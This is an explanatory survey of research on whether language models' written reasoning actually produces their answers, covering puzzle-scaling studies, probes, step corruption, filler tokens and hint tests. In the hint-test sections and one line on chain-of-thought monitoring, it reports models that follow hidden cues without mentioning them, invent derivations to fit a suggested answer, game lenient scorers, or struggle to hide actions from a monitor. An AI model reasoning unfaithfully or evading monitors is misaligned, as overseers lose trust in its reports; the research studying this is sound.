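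For products of a four-digit and a two-digit number, a size missing from the training data, 82.3% of the correct answers had at least one mistake in their written steps. Someone who followed those steps would usually have got the product wrong.

Even when their answers were wrong, the models also got some digits right by using simple rules. The product of 347 and 58 must end in 6, because 7 × 8 = 56. It must lie between 300 × 50 = 15,000 and 400 × 60 = 24,000, so it has five digits and begins with 1 or 2. Giving credit for each correct digit rewards these rules as if they were multiplication.

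### How small errors add up

Dziri and colleagues also proved that if a solver has a fixed chance of error at each step and rarely recovers from a mistake, its chance of a correct answer falls exponentially with the number of steps. They note that this holds for any such solver, including a person as well as a language model.

The Tower of Hanoi puzzle makes the effect easy to calculate. It has three pegs, one holding a stack of discs with the largest at the bottom. The player has to rebuild the stack on another peg, moving one disc at a time and never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. To move n discs, the player moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disc, and moves the n − 1 back on top of it. Each extra disc doubles the number of moves and adds one, so n discs take 2ⁿ − 1 moves. If the solver gets each move right with probability p, it solves the puzzle with probability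 p raised to the power 2ⁿ − 1.

| Discs | Moves | Solved at 99.9% accuracy per move | Solved at 99.99% accuracy per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 88% | 99% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% | 66% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 0% | 4% |

A correct procedure carried out with 99.9% accuracy per move solves most seven-disc Tower of Hanoi puzzles but almost no twelve-disc ones. Plotted against the number of discs, its success rate appears to collapse, even though the procedure is the same throughout.

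A solver that can correct itself does much better than one that can't. Suppose it goes wrong on one move in 1,000 and then has a 1 in 100 chance of getting back on track at each later move. By the formula in Dziri and colleagues' proof, its chance of being on track settles at 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.001), or about 91%, however long the puzzle is.

### The Illusion of Thinking

The best-known experiment with problems of adjustable size came from Apple. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles:

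- In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue checkers swap sides along a line, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is there.
- In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks into a given order.

A program checked every move, so the researchers could find the first mistake. They compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models with and without long reasoning, giving each model 25 attempts at each puzzle size. The versions without long reasoning did as well or better on small puzzles, the reasoning versions did better on medium ones, and both failed completely on large ones. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight discs.

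More surprisingly, the models' reasoning got longer as the puzzles grew, up to about the point where accuracy collapsed, and then got shorter, although the models mostly had plenty of room to continue. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's o3-mini. Giving the models an algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping didn't help. However, the Checker Jumping algorithm searches by trying every possible move and backtracking, so following it takes far more work than writing out the solution.

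A constant error rate per move doesn't fit these results well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five discs, which take 31 moves. Even if it solved only 95% of those puzzles, the same error rate per move would let it solve about 66% of eight-disc puzzles, but it solved almost none. Its first mistake with ten discs often came around move 100, but with twelve discs it sometimes came before move 50. A solver using the same procedure with the same error rate should get at least as far with twelve discs. Having more discs to keep track of may cause more slips, or the model may have been using a pattern it had learned for smaller puzzles.

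The same model failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11 moves. It typically went wrong by the fourth move. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the web contains few examples of larger River Crossing puzzles, so the models may have seen few in training.

### Output limits and impossible puzzles

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely with Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) blamed the design of the experiment. The full list of moves for a large Tower of Hanoi is very long, and one model had written "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". Lawsen estimated that each move takes about ten tokens (words or pieces of words), so a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for about 12 discs. Since most models had collapsed before nine discs, he argued that they were choosing to stop early.

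In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues answered that the first wrong move usually came long before the end of the list, but they removed puzzles with more than 12 discs anyway. They also tested whether the usual random choice among likely tokens was causing the mistakes, by making DeepSeek-R1 always choose the most likely next token. It then failed at eight discs, where it had succeeded 18.2% of the time with random choice. This rules out random choice as the main cause, but a model that makes no random choices can still be unreliable on particular moves.

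Lawsen was clearly right about River Crossing. Six or more pairs cannot cross when the boat holds three people, but Apple had counted the models' failures on these impossible puzzles as errors. Apple's revised paper leaves these puzzles out and notes that performance had mostly collapsed at three pairs.

Lawsen also asked several models to write a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 discs, instead of listing all 32,767 moves. They nearly always succeeded, though he ran only a few trials. But this program is a standard exercise that probably appears many times in the training text, so a model could write it from memory. Writing the program also doesn't show that a model could carry out the procedure itself.

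*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025) tested whether the output limit explained the failures on Tower of Hanoi by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, each time starting from the current position. The model still struggled from about eight discs, so long answers were not the whole problem. But it solved River Crossing puzzles with 100 pairs when the boat held four.

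That puzzle is easy despite needing 197 crossings, because one pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others across one pair at a time. The model did much worse with four or five pairs and a boat for three, even though those solutions are far shorter. The number of steps is therefore a poor measure of difficulty unless the steps stay equally hard.

### Newer models

Bubeck told Quanta Magazine in 2026 that the Apple results were "wrong" and came from a quirk in the training of models that are now obsolete. He said that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have this problem, and that it would be interesting to revisit the results. Nobody appears to have tested his claim publicly by rerunning the four puzzles on those models.

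Experiments on other puzzles show that the shortening also occurs in models newer than those Apple tested, but not always. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) reports how many of five puzzles GPT-5 (2025) solved at each level and how many tokens it wrote on average.

| Puzzle | Trivial | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keen | 5 of 5 (2,319) | 5 of 5 (5,098) | 5 of 5 (13,840) | 0 of 5 (40,030) |
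| Mosaic | 5 of 5 (1,206) | 5 of 5 (3,708) | 4 of 5 (21,926) | 0 of 5 (8,904) |
| Galaxies | 5 of 5 (8,991) | 2 of 5 (21,186) | 0 of 5 (17,833) | 0 of 5 (5,402) |

GPT-5 wrote less when it failed the hardest Mosaic and Galaxies puzzles, but on the hardest Keen puzzles it wrote almost three times as much as on the level below and still solved none.

GPT-5.5 also loses accuracy as problems get more complex. In all six types of task in *MechReasoner* (2026), a test of reasoning about simple physical systems, it scored 19.6 to 75 percentage points lower on the most complex questions than on the simplest. But a noisy procedure would also lose accuracy, and this test doesn't show whether GPT-5.5's reasoning gets shorter. Other recent results vary widely by model. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) found that GPT-5 Pro completed about 80% of its tasks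 and almost never broke down, while Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open model, broke down in nearly half.

### Noise or a shortcut

The shape of the accuracy curve can separate a noisy procedure from stored answers if the two would produce different curves. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, found such a case in shift ciphers, which move each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 3, "CAT" becomes "FDW". A solver can decode a shift of 25 by going one letter forward instead of 25 back, so the middle shift, 13, takes the most steps.

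On a shift cipher, a noisy procedure should do worst at shifts around 13 and better towards either end. A system relying on memory should do best at 13, because internet forums often use that shift to hide spoilers. When GPT-4 decoded one letter at a time, its accuracy fell as the shift grew and recovered between 20 and 25, but it also jumped at 13. It did better when the answer was a common word than when it was a nonsense string, with accuracy ranging from 26% to 70%. When the researchers replaced the letters with numbers, GPT-4 was nearly perfect, so it could evidently do the arithmetic. Its results on letters reflected both a noisy procedure and memory.

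The point where accuracy breaks down relative to the training data also matters. GPT-3's accuracy in multiplication broke down just where its training examples stopped, and noise in carrying out a procedure would not explain that.

Whether a model's errors are random or consistent provides further evidence. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) gave models the best strategy for Checker Jumping and the Tower of Hanoi and asked for each move separately, showing only the current position. In one version, they repeated each question until one answer was three votes ahead. Voting removes random errors, which differ between attempts, but not errors that a model makes consistently.

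In the Tower of Hanoi, the error rate of OpenAI's o4-mini stayed at or below 8% on every move in puzzles with up to 12 discs, so voting works well there. In Checker Jumping, GPT-5.2 with voting solved 20% of puzzles with 13 checkers on each side, 100% with 14, none with 15, 96% with 16 and none with 17. It was nearly always right on most moves but wrong more than half the time on a few, whereas random slips would have produced a smooth decline. The difficult moves differed from model to model, so they don't seem to be intrinsically hard. When Pushkin and Abbé had GPT-5.2 predict eight moves at a time on disputed moves and combined overlapping predictions, it solved every puzzle with up to 16 checkers on each side and 80% of those with 17.

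A consistent error can also reveal the rule behind it. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) studied wrong answers to ARC puzzles, in which a solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new one. They had a language model make small changes to a program for the correct rule and kept the versions that reproduced a particular wrong answer exactly. This worked for about half of the wrong answers from both people and reasoning models. The correct rule in one puzzle was to pick the least common object, but one person's answer fitted picking the rightmost object, which works in the first two examples and fails in the third. The method can't identify the rule for certain, because more than one program often gives the same answer. But the results are good evidence that many wrong answers,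 including people's, come from an oversimplified rule rather than random slips.

### Shortcuts that make no errors

A system can also get every answer right without working step by step. For example, a lift might serve three floors and have two buttons, "up" and "down", which do nothing when the lift can't go further. It starts on floor 1, and someone presses up, up, down, up, down, down, up, up. Tracking the lift one press at a time takes eight steps and ends on floor 3.

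In the other method, the solver works out what each pair of presses does from every starting floor. "Up, up" takes the lift to floor 3 from anywhere. "Down, up" takes it to floor 2 from floors 1 and 2, and back to floor 3 from floor 3. The solver then combines neighbouring pairs into groups of four, and the groups of four into one group of eight. It can handle all the groups in a round at the same time, so eight presses take three rounds and 1,024 take ten.

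*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) uses this method to show that a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, can do such calculations in far fewer layers than there are steps. Each layer is a stage of processing that builds on the results of the one before. The paper defines a shortcut as any solution with far fewer layers than steps. The network also doesn't need a table of every possible sequence, which for 1,024 presses of two buttons would have 2¹⁰²⁴ entries.

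Whether this counts as a shortcut under the definition used here depends on which intermediate results the problem requires. The network never works out which floor the lift is on after the fifth press, but it computes the effect of each group of presses and uses those effects to reach the answer. This is closer to the method in Levesque's Book D, which adds two columns at a time, than to the keyword clerk's rule.

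A longer sequence won't expose such a network if it is still within the length the network covers. Beyond that length the network may fail, because its number of layers is fixed. Perfect accuracy up to 1,000 presses is therefore possible with either method, and a tester who needs to know which one the network uses has to look at its internal activity.

### Reasoning length and human thinking time

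People take longer over harder problems, and researchers can compare that time with the length of a reasoning model's chain of thought. MIT News describes a 2025 study led by Evelina Fedorenko of MIT, which found that the problems that need the most processing from reasoning models also take people the longest. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, give the main figures for DeepSeek-R1. Within a task, the correlation between the length of its reasoning and people's response times averaged 0.57, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Across the averages of the seven tasks it was 0.97, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because it rests on only seven points. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) reports correlations from 0.34 to 0.89 within single tasks.

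Part of the match between a model's reasoning length and people's response times could come from question length, since long questions take longer to read. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) tested this on problems that ask for the best explanation of some facts. Question length correlated with people's response times at 0.67, but reasoning length was still linked to response time after the researchers corrected for question length.

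In *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) objected that a correlation doesn't show that the extra text helps the model reach its answer. When they changed the length of GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning, or removed it entirely, the model's accuracy barely changed in five of six tasks. The model also wrote about as much when adding one-digit numbers as when adding two-digit ones. The researchers suggest that it learned to write more for harder problems because its training data paired harder problems with longer solutions.

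Hu and Wang found that the model's effort setting, which is supposed to control how much it reasons, hardly changed the length of its reasoning on arithmetic. Comparing low and high settings is therefore a weak test, though this doesn't explain why removing the reasoning made so little difference. They then compared easier and harder sums, such as ones without and with carrying, and the models wrote more for the harder sums in 47 of 48 comparisons. Carrying doesn't make a question longer, so the length of the reasoning must reflect something about the calculation. But a model could have learned from examples that sums with carrying tend to have longer solutions, so this result doesn't settle whether it uses the written reasoning to carry.

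The match between human and model effort also fails to hold when researchers compare several attempts at the same problem. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, found that reasoning models write more on wrong attempts than on correct ones, while people spend less time on wrong attempts. Averages for each problem hide this difference because people and models both spend more effort on harder problems.

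## Testing whether the written reasoning produces the answer

Vankov and colleagues found that removing a model's written reasoning had little effect on its accuracy on most tasks, so the text evidently contributed little there, however sensible it looked. Similarly, an inspector who only reads the boxes will find nothing wrong with the travel office clerk who fills in every box correctly but decides by the word "student". To test whether the clerk uses the boxes, the inspector can change the age from 22 to 32 before the clerk picks up the stamp, and see whether the clerk still grants the pass.

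Sometimes the written reasoning and the answer visibly disagree. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16, then adds up the sides using the correct length, 13, without mentioning the change. *Yet another study doubts that LLM reasoning shows true logic* (The Decoder) describes a Google Gemini model that correctly reasoned that 1776 was a leap year, then concluded that the United States was founded in a normal year. In both cases, something other than the written steps must have produced part of the answer.

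More often the text and the answer agree, and a reader can't tell whether one led to the other. Barez and colleagues list four conditions a chain of thought must meet to explain an answer. Each step has to matter, so that changing it could change the conclusion. The conclusion has to depend on the steps, not on something else that the steps merely justify. The text has to include every important influence, and the steps have to follow logically. A careful reader can check the logic, but checking the other three usually takes an experiment.

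### Two readings of the text

Bubeck thinks the written text is the reasoning. When Quanta Magazine asked whether OpenAI's geometry proof had relied on outside software, he replied that the company had released the chain of thought and that anyone could look at it. But OpenAI had released a summary that two experts had rewritten with the help of another model.

Kambhampati hypothesizes that models use approximate retrieval, stitching answers together from similar worked solutions in their training text. On this view, the written steps add words to the model's input that make a suitable continuation more likely, rather than recording a train of thought. A person might mumble to jog their memory in much the same way. Related words may help more, but the words needn't be true or even readable. Kambhampati accepts that the text improves the answers. *Position* (2025), a paper from his group,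 objects only to treating the text as something a user can interpret.

These readings imply different results when an experimenter alters the text. If the text is the reasoning, an error in an important step should usually lead to a wrong answer. If the text only prompts the model's recall, other text of the same general kind should work about as well.

### Cutting the reasoning short

The simplest test is to stop the model partway through its reasoning and make it answer at once. If it gives the same answer it would have given later, it didn't need the rest of the text to reach that answer.

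Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, did this with two large open reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. They used two sets of multiple-choice questions with four options each. MMLU-Redux is a cleaned-up version of MMLU, and most of its questions ask for knowledge that a model can recall. GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, which tend to need several steps. At many points in each chain of thought, the researchers tried to find the model's final answer in three ways:

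- They forced an answer by cutting off the text and asking the model to choose an option.
- They used a probe, a small classifier trained to read a piece of information from a model's internal activity. This one predicted which option the model would eventually choose.
- They gave the text so far to another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and asked which option the writer had settled on. It could also reply that the text didn't show this yet.

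The third method measures what someone could learn by monitoring the text. On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were accurate near the start, while the reader of the text reached similar accuracy only later. DeepSeek-R1's answer was in effect fixed early, but its text continued as if the answer were still open. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually.

Boppana and colleagues measured this by comparing how fast each method's accuracy rose as the text went on. In the table, 0 means that accuracy rose at the same rate for the reader of the text as for the other method.

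| Model and questions | Probe compared with reader | Forced answer compared with reader |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The contrast between easy and hard questions is very clear for DeepSeek-R1. It is weaker for GPT-OSS-120B, where the gap on hard questions is still about half as large as on easy ones.

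One MMLU question asked what "New World Order" meant. The probe predicted DeepSeek-R1's answer with more than 90% confidence before the model had written anything, yet the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. Another question asked for the output of a line of Python 3 code. The probe first favoured the answer that would be right in Python 2. At step 38 the model wrote about the difference between the versions, and the probe's prediction changed to match.

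Boppana and colleagues found that moments of backtracking, reconsideration or sudden realisation were less than half as common per step in responses where the probe was at least 90% confident throughout. Phrases such as "wait" or "aha" therefore carry some information about whether the model is undecided. But they didn't reliably come just before or after a shift in the probe's prediction, so one "aha" is poor evidence that the model changed its mind at that point.

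Stopping early also saves computation. Boppana and colleagues report savings of up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy. They also report that stopping DeepSeek-R1 once the probe was 95% confident saved 68% on MMLU, and stopping at 80% confidence saved 50% on GPQA-Diamond, with 97% of the original accuracy kept in both cases. The two figures for GPQA-Diamond don't agree, so the saving is less certain on hard questions than on easy ones.

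A model that reaches its answer before writing out its reasoning isn't necessarily taking a shortcut. A question about the meaning of a historical term requires few intermediate results, so a model can recall the answer and then write three pages without having skipped any necessary steps. An early answer is more suspicious when the question requires several steps, but the model may have worked them out internally before writing anything. Forcing the model to answer early can't distinguish this from a guess based on a cue.

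### Changing single steps

Forcing an early answer shows whether the rest of the text was needed, but not which earlier steps the model used. In *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested steps one at a time by slightly changing the numbers in them. After each change, they cut the text off, added "The final result is", and measured how likely the model was to give its original answer.

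They tested every step twice, because a single test can miss a step that matters. Suppose a model works out that a side is 13 and repeats the result two lines later. Corrupting the second mention may have no effect, because the model can still read the first. In the second test, the researchers therefore also corrupted all the earlier steps and checked whether the step alone could bring back the original answer. A step's score is the average size of the two effects:

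score = ½ × (|effect with earlier steps intact| + |effect with earlier steps corrupted|)

Suppose the model gives its original answer with probability 0.90 when everything is intact and 0.88 when only this step is wrong. With the earlier steps corrupted, the probabilities are 0.30 with the correct step and 0.10 with the wrong one. The step's effects are 0.02 and 0.20, so its score is their average, 0.11.

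Most steps scored far lower. On MATH, a set of competition problems, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.005 or less. The share was about 35% for Kimi K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron 3 Super, both much larger models. On the harder AIME problems, only 6.4% of the steps written by a small version of DeepSeek-R1 scored above 0.3. Steps in which a model checks its own work also sometimes had almost no effect. Zhao and colleagues call the low-scoring steps decorative. Deleting the lowest-scoring half of the steps preserved most of the accuracy, while deleting the highest-scoring steps quickly ruined it.

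The deletion experiment is good evidence that much of the text is unnecessary. But a low score for one step doesn't show that the model ignored it. If the step is changed to "7 × 8 = 54", the model may notice the mistake and carry on with 56. The test also measures only the effect on an immediate answer, and it works best in mathematics, where a step has numbers to change.

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, left the steps unchanged, had the model continue 50 times from each one, and counted how often it reached its original answer. They called a step consequential if that share changed by more than 10 percentage points after it. They used small Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, mostly with their long reasoning mode switched off.

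In one geometry solution, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup and should check again. The chance of reaching its final answer stayed the same. Later it wrote a similar sentence, saying that the error might be in the coordinates of point A, and the chance rose from about 52% to 94% because the model had found a wrong sign.

Consequential steps were rare, making up about 2% of all steps in the smallest model without long reasoning. Almost every response to the hard AIME problems contained at least one, but responses to easier sets such as GSM8K often had none.

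Du and colleagues also tested whether a language model could identify the steps that mattered by reading the solution. On their scale, guessing would score about 0.02, and noise in the measurements would limit even a perfect judge to about 0.5 to 0.6. Models trained for the task scored 0.28 to 0.30 on solutions that ended in a wrong answer, but at most 0.10 on correct ones. Wrong solutions may be easier because the step that matters is often the sentence that states the wrong answer. Untrained models did much worse, so asking a chatbot which steps mattered is a poor substitute for testing the steps.

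Du and colleagues point out that their method can miss a step that a model reliably takes and uses. Suppose a strong model always solves a certain logic puzzle by working out the same part first. Writing down this part doesn't change the model's chance of success, which was already 100%, so the method doesn't count the step as consequential, even if the model couldn't have finished without it. The method finds the points at which the outcome was still uncertain.

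Du and colleagues found that, with long reasoning switched on, the share of responses likely to succeed from the first step rose from 24% to 61%. They take this to mean that the model had effectively solved more of the problems before it began to write. But their reruns from the first step included all of the reasoning that followed, so a high chance of success at the start shows that the model reliably solves the problem when it can write, not that it already knows the answer.

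### Replacing the text

Researchers have tested whether the words in a chain of thought matter by replacing them with meaningless filler, such as a row of dots. A language model does a fixed amount of processing for each token, so even dots give it more computation before it answers.

Early commercial models such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with filler dots than when they answered at once. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) then showed that a small model could learn to use the dots. One task was to decide whether a list contains three numbers whose digits add up to a multiple of 10 in every column. For example, 75, 22 and 13 qualify, because 7 + 2 + 1 and 5 + 2 + 3 are both 10. With dots, the model reached 100% on this task and 94% on another, but it could solve neither without them. It learned to use the dots only from training examples that spelled out sums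 it could work on in parallel, not from examples in which each step depended on the one before.

Large models have since begun to benefit from filler text without any such training. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) put filler (dots, counting or the alphabet) between the question and the answer. On small systems of equations, it raised the accuracy of DeepSeek V3 from 31% to 61% and of Kimi K2 from 18% to 36%. On questions such as Mozart's age at death plus 93, DeepSeek V3 rose from 54% to 72%. When a question required two facts, accuracy rose only from 21% to 24%. Scrambled sequences helped less than orderly ones, and filler placed before the question didn't help at all.

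These models were still working out intermediate results. Brauer and colleagues could read many of these results, such as Mozart's age, from the internal activity at the dots. When they copied this activity from one question to another, the model's answer shifted towards the first question's answer, though it rarely changed completely. An answer can therefore be independent of the visible words without being a shortcut. By the definition used here, a model that works out a value while printing dots and then uses it is deliberating.

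In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) from Kambhampati's group replaced the right steps with readable but irrelevant ones. They used mazes because a program can check every step of a maze search. They trained small models from scratch on 500,000 mazes, each followed by a log of the search for the goal and then the path. The logs came from A*, a standard search method that tries the most promising squares first. For a second set of models, they shuffled the logs so that each maze came with another maze's log.

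Models trained on paths alone solved 10.0% of new mazes, compared with 79.9% for models trained with the correct logs and 83.3% for those trained with the shuffled logs. On some unfamiliar kinds of maze, the models trained with shuffled logs did much better than those trained with correct ones. Accuracy fell when only some of the training logs were wrong, then recovered as the share of wrong logs approached 100%. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that the consistency of the text matters more than its meaning.

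Models trained on correct logs didn't always write correct ones. When a model trained on one type of maze got the path right, its log was valid 97.7% of the time. For a model trained on a second type, the figure was 81.1%. Further training that rewarded only correct paths raised the second model's accuracy from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct answers with valid logs fell to 43.4%.

This is good evidence for part of Kambhampati's reading, since a log of the wrong maze can't contain the steps needed to solve the right one. But it doesn't show that the model looked up a stored path, because the model might have used the log as Pfau and colleagues' model used dots, as room for calculations that the words don't show. It also doesn't show that the models trained on correct logs ignored them, because the main experiment changed the training data, not the log that a trained model had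 just written. A model trained on wrong logs can learn to solve mazes without using what the logs say, even if a model trained on correct logs relies on it.

### Planting a hint

The tests above all change the reasoning text. Another test adds a hint to the question and checks whether the reasoning text mentions it. If the model switches to the suggested answer when the hint is added, the hint must have influenced the answer. If the chain of thought doesn't mention the hint, it has left out the deciding cause.

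Barez and colleagues review the main results. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues ordered the answer options in a prompt's example questions so that the correct one always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose that letter for the next question, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models justified their answers without mentioning the pattern. In 2025, Chen and colleagues put a suggested answer in the prompt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the suggestion in about 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39%.

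A model can work backwards from a hint. In one case, the prompt contained a trigonometry problem and the suggestion that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation in which a cosine came out as 0.8, the value it needed to reach 4. The text did not show that it had chosen this value to fit the answer.

Hint tests can make chains of thought look worse than they are, as Barez and colleagues acknowledge, because a text may leave out the hint and still contain steps that the model used. Du and colleagues checked for such steps by rerunning a small Qwen3 model on 100 accounts of everyday conduct, in which most readers thought the author had done wrong. The model gave the opposite verdict 95% of the time when the prompt suggested it and 37% of the time when it didn't. A consequential step appeared in 15% of the responses with the hint and 58% of those without. In most cases, the hint had settled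 the verdict before the model wrote its reasons.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, combined hints with forced answers to detect shortcuts. They count a response as shortcut reasoning if its answer passes only while a hint or a flaw in the scoring is present, and fails once the researchers remove it. They created such responses in three ways:

- The prompt told the model that a Stanford professor thought the answer was a certain number, which was the right one.
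- The model trained on questions whose index number was the answer, so a problem with the answer 42 would be number 42.
- The model trained with a scoring program that accepted any answer divisible by 5, as well as the right one.

For the first two, the researchers asked the question again without the hint. For the third, they rescored the same answer with a correct scoring program.

This definition is easy to apply, but it differs from the one used here because it classifies a response by what happens when the cue is removed, not by how the model computed the answer. A model that copied the professor's answer but could also have solved the problem would count as a faithful reasoner.

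The researchers then forced an answer after every step and measured how concentrated the model's probabilities were on a few possible answers. The model became more certain gradually in faithful responses, but was often certain from the start in shortcut responses. They built a detector from this difference and tested it on three small models with 3 or 4 billion parameters. Given one shortcut response and one faithful one, the detector would rank them correctly 78% to 95% of the time in mathematics and 64% to 77% of the time on questions about code. GPT-4o, which only read the text, did considerably worse in mathematics and hardly worked on some of the code tests. Asking the models how confident they were was also unreliable, because they often reported less confidence when taking the shortcut.

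Early certainty alone doesn't show that a model took a shortcut, because Boppana and colleagues found the same pattern when DeepSeek-R1 simply knew the answer. The detector worked partly because the researchers chose difficult mathematics problems, on which a model without a hint had little reason to be certain early. On a mix of easy and hard questions, it would probably flag many of the easy ones.

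### Comparing the stated rule with the answer

In hint tests, the model's written reasoning leaves out the shortcut. In other cases the shortcut appears in the text, and the evaluator can find it by asking for the rule and reading the reply. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked models for their rules on ConceptARC, a set of 480 simple coloured-grid puzzles. The puzzles have the same format as the ARC puzzles that LeGris and colleagues studied, and each one tests a basic idea, such as "inside" or "above".

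The researchers gave the puzzles to OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, with the colours written as numbers. Each model's answer had to include the finished grid and the rule in words, separate from the chain of thought. Because a stated rule can be as misleading as any other explanation, the researchers checked whether each rule matched its grid. It did in more than 90% of the cases they examined, whether the grid was right or wrong.

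One puzzle requires removing the top and bottom objects. Claude's rule matched this. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by the number that stood for their colour, and remove the first two. This worked on the examples but gave the wrong answer for the new grid. Another puzzle requires picking the colour in the middle. Claude looked for the rarest colour numbers and returned the second smallest, which happened to be right.

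With medium reasoning effort and access to Python, o3 solved 75.6% of the puzzles, slightly more than the 73% that people scored in an earlier study. But about 27% of its correct grids came with a rule that was wrong or missed the intended idea. The share was also about 27% for Gemini, 19% for Claude and 7% for people. The researchers couldn't classify another 19% of the rules that people gave for correct grids. If all of those had missed the idea, which is unlikely, people would have been about level with o3.

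Gemini's rule is a shortcut because it replaces the property the puzzle calls for, an object's position, with a surface feature that happens to give the same answer. It is still a shortcut even though sorting shapes by size and colour number takes more work than finding the top one. The colour numbers were a by-product of how the researchers wrote the grids down. People saw pictures without these numbers, so the comparison partly reflects what each group was shown.

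When the models saw the puzzles as pictures, their scores instead understated how often they found the intended rule. o3 got only 29.2% of the grids right but stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the puzzles, so it often found the rule and then failed to draw the result. Beger and colleagues also ran 48 of the puzzles three times, and the type of rule stayed the same across all three runs in only about 55% of cases. A rule that a model states once is therefore weak evidence of how it usually solves that puzzle.

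### Tasks too hard to do without the text

The results for easy and hard questions suggest that the written reasoning matters more when a model can't reach the answer without it. Boppana and colleagues saw this when they compared versions of DeepSeek-R1 on the same MMLU questions. Using a probe, they could read the largest model's answer from its internal activity almost at once. For the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe started near chance and became accurate only in the second half of the text. One model can recall an answer that another has to work out in writing, so each test result applies only to the model and task tested.

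There is also a theoretical reason to expect this. Pfau and colleagues explain that a transformer answering at once has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can do in sequence. According to the standard theory, this means it can't solve large enough versions of some problems, such as working out whether two points in a network are connected. Writing down intermediate results removes the limit, because the model can read them back and continue from there. Dots don't remove it, because they allow more calculations side by side but not a longer sequence. A model that reliably solves large problems of this kind must therefore be storing intermediate results in its text in some form.

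Emmons and colleagues found in 2025 that when a task is too hard for a model to do without its chain of thought, the model struggles to hide what it is doing from a monitor that reads the text. Reading a chain of thought is therefore most informative on difficult tasks.

Even when a model needs its written reasoning, the text may not mean what it seems to. The maze models solved only 10% of the mazes without a log, but a log of the wrong maze helped them as much as a log of the right one. To show that a model uses the steps a reader sees, an evaluator has to change an intermediate result and check whether the answer changes to match. For example, if a model writes that one part of a bill comes to 40 euros and the evaluator changes this to 50, a total that rises by 10 is much better evidence than a total that is wrong by some other amount.

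Outsiders can run this test only on models whose reasoning they can edit. OpenAI has not shown the raw chains of thought of its reasoning models since 2024, and Google DeepMind and Anthropic have adopted the same policy. The summary that OpenAI released with its geometry proof can help a mathematician follow the argument, but nobody outside the company can change a line of the original reasoning and see what the model does next.

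## Looking for the intermediate steps inside the model

An evaluator can change a 40 to a 50 in a model's written reasoning only if there is some. When a language model answers at once, any intermediate results exist only in its internal activity, the numbers it computes between reading the question and choosing its first word. Brauer and colleagues read Mozart's age from that activity while a model was printing dots. An evaluator with access to these numbers can test them much as one would test the text:

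1. Decide which intermediate result the problem calls for.
2. Find where the model represents it.
3. Change it to another value and leave the rest alone.
4. Check whether the answer changes to the one that follows from the new value.

A model can complete "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin" by first identifying the state as Texas, or by relying on an association learned from texts that mention Dallas and Austin together. If it uses the state, replacing its internal representation of Texas with that of California should change the answer to "Sacramento". If it relies only on the association, it should still answer "Austin".

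### Reading the activity with a probe

A transformer represents each token as a long list of numbers, often several thousand. Every layer updates these lists, partly by moving information from one token to another, and the list at the last token determines the next word. A single number rarely represents a specific concept such as Texas, because a model represents far more concepts than there are numbers in a list. Researchers therefore look for patterns across many numbers.

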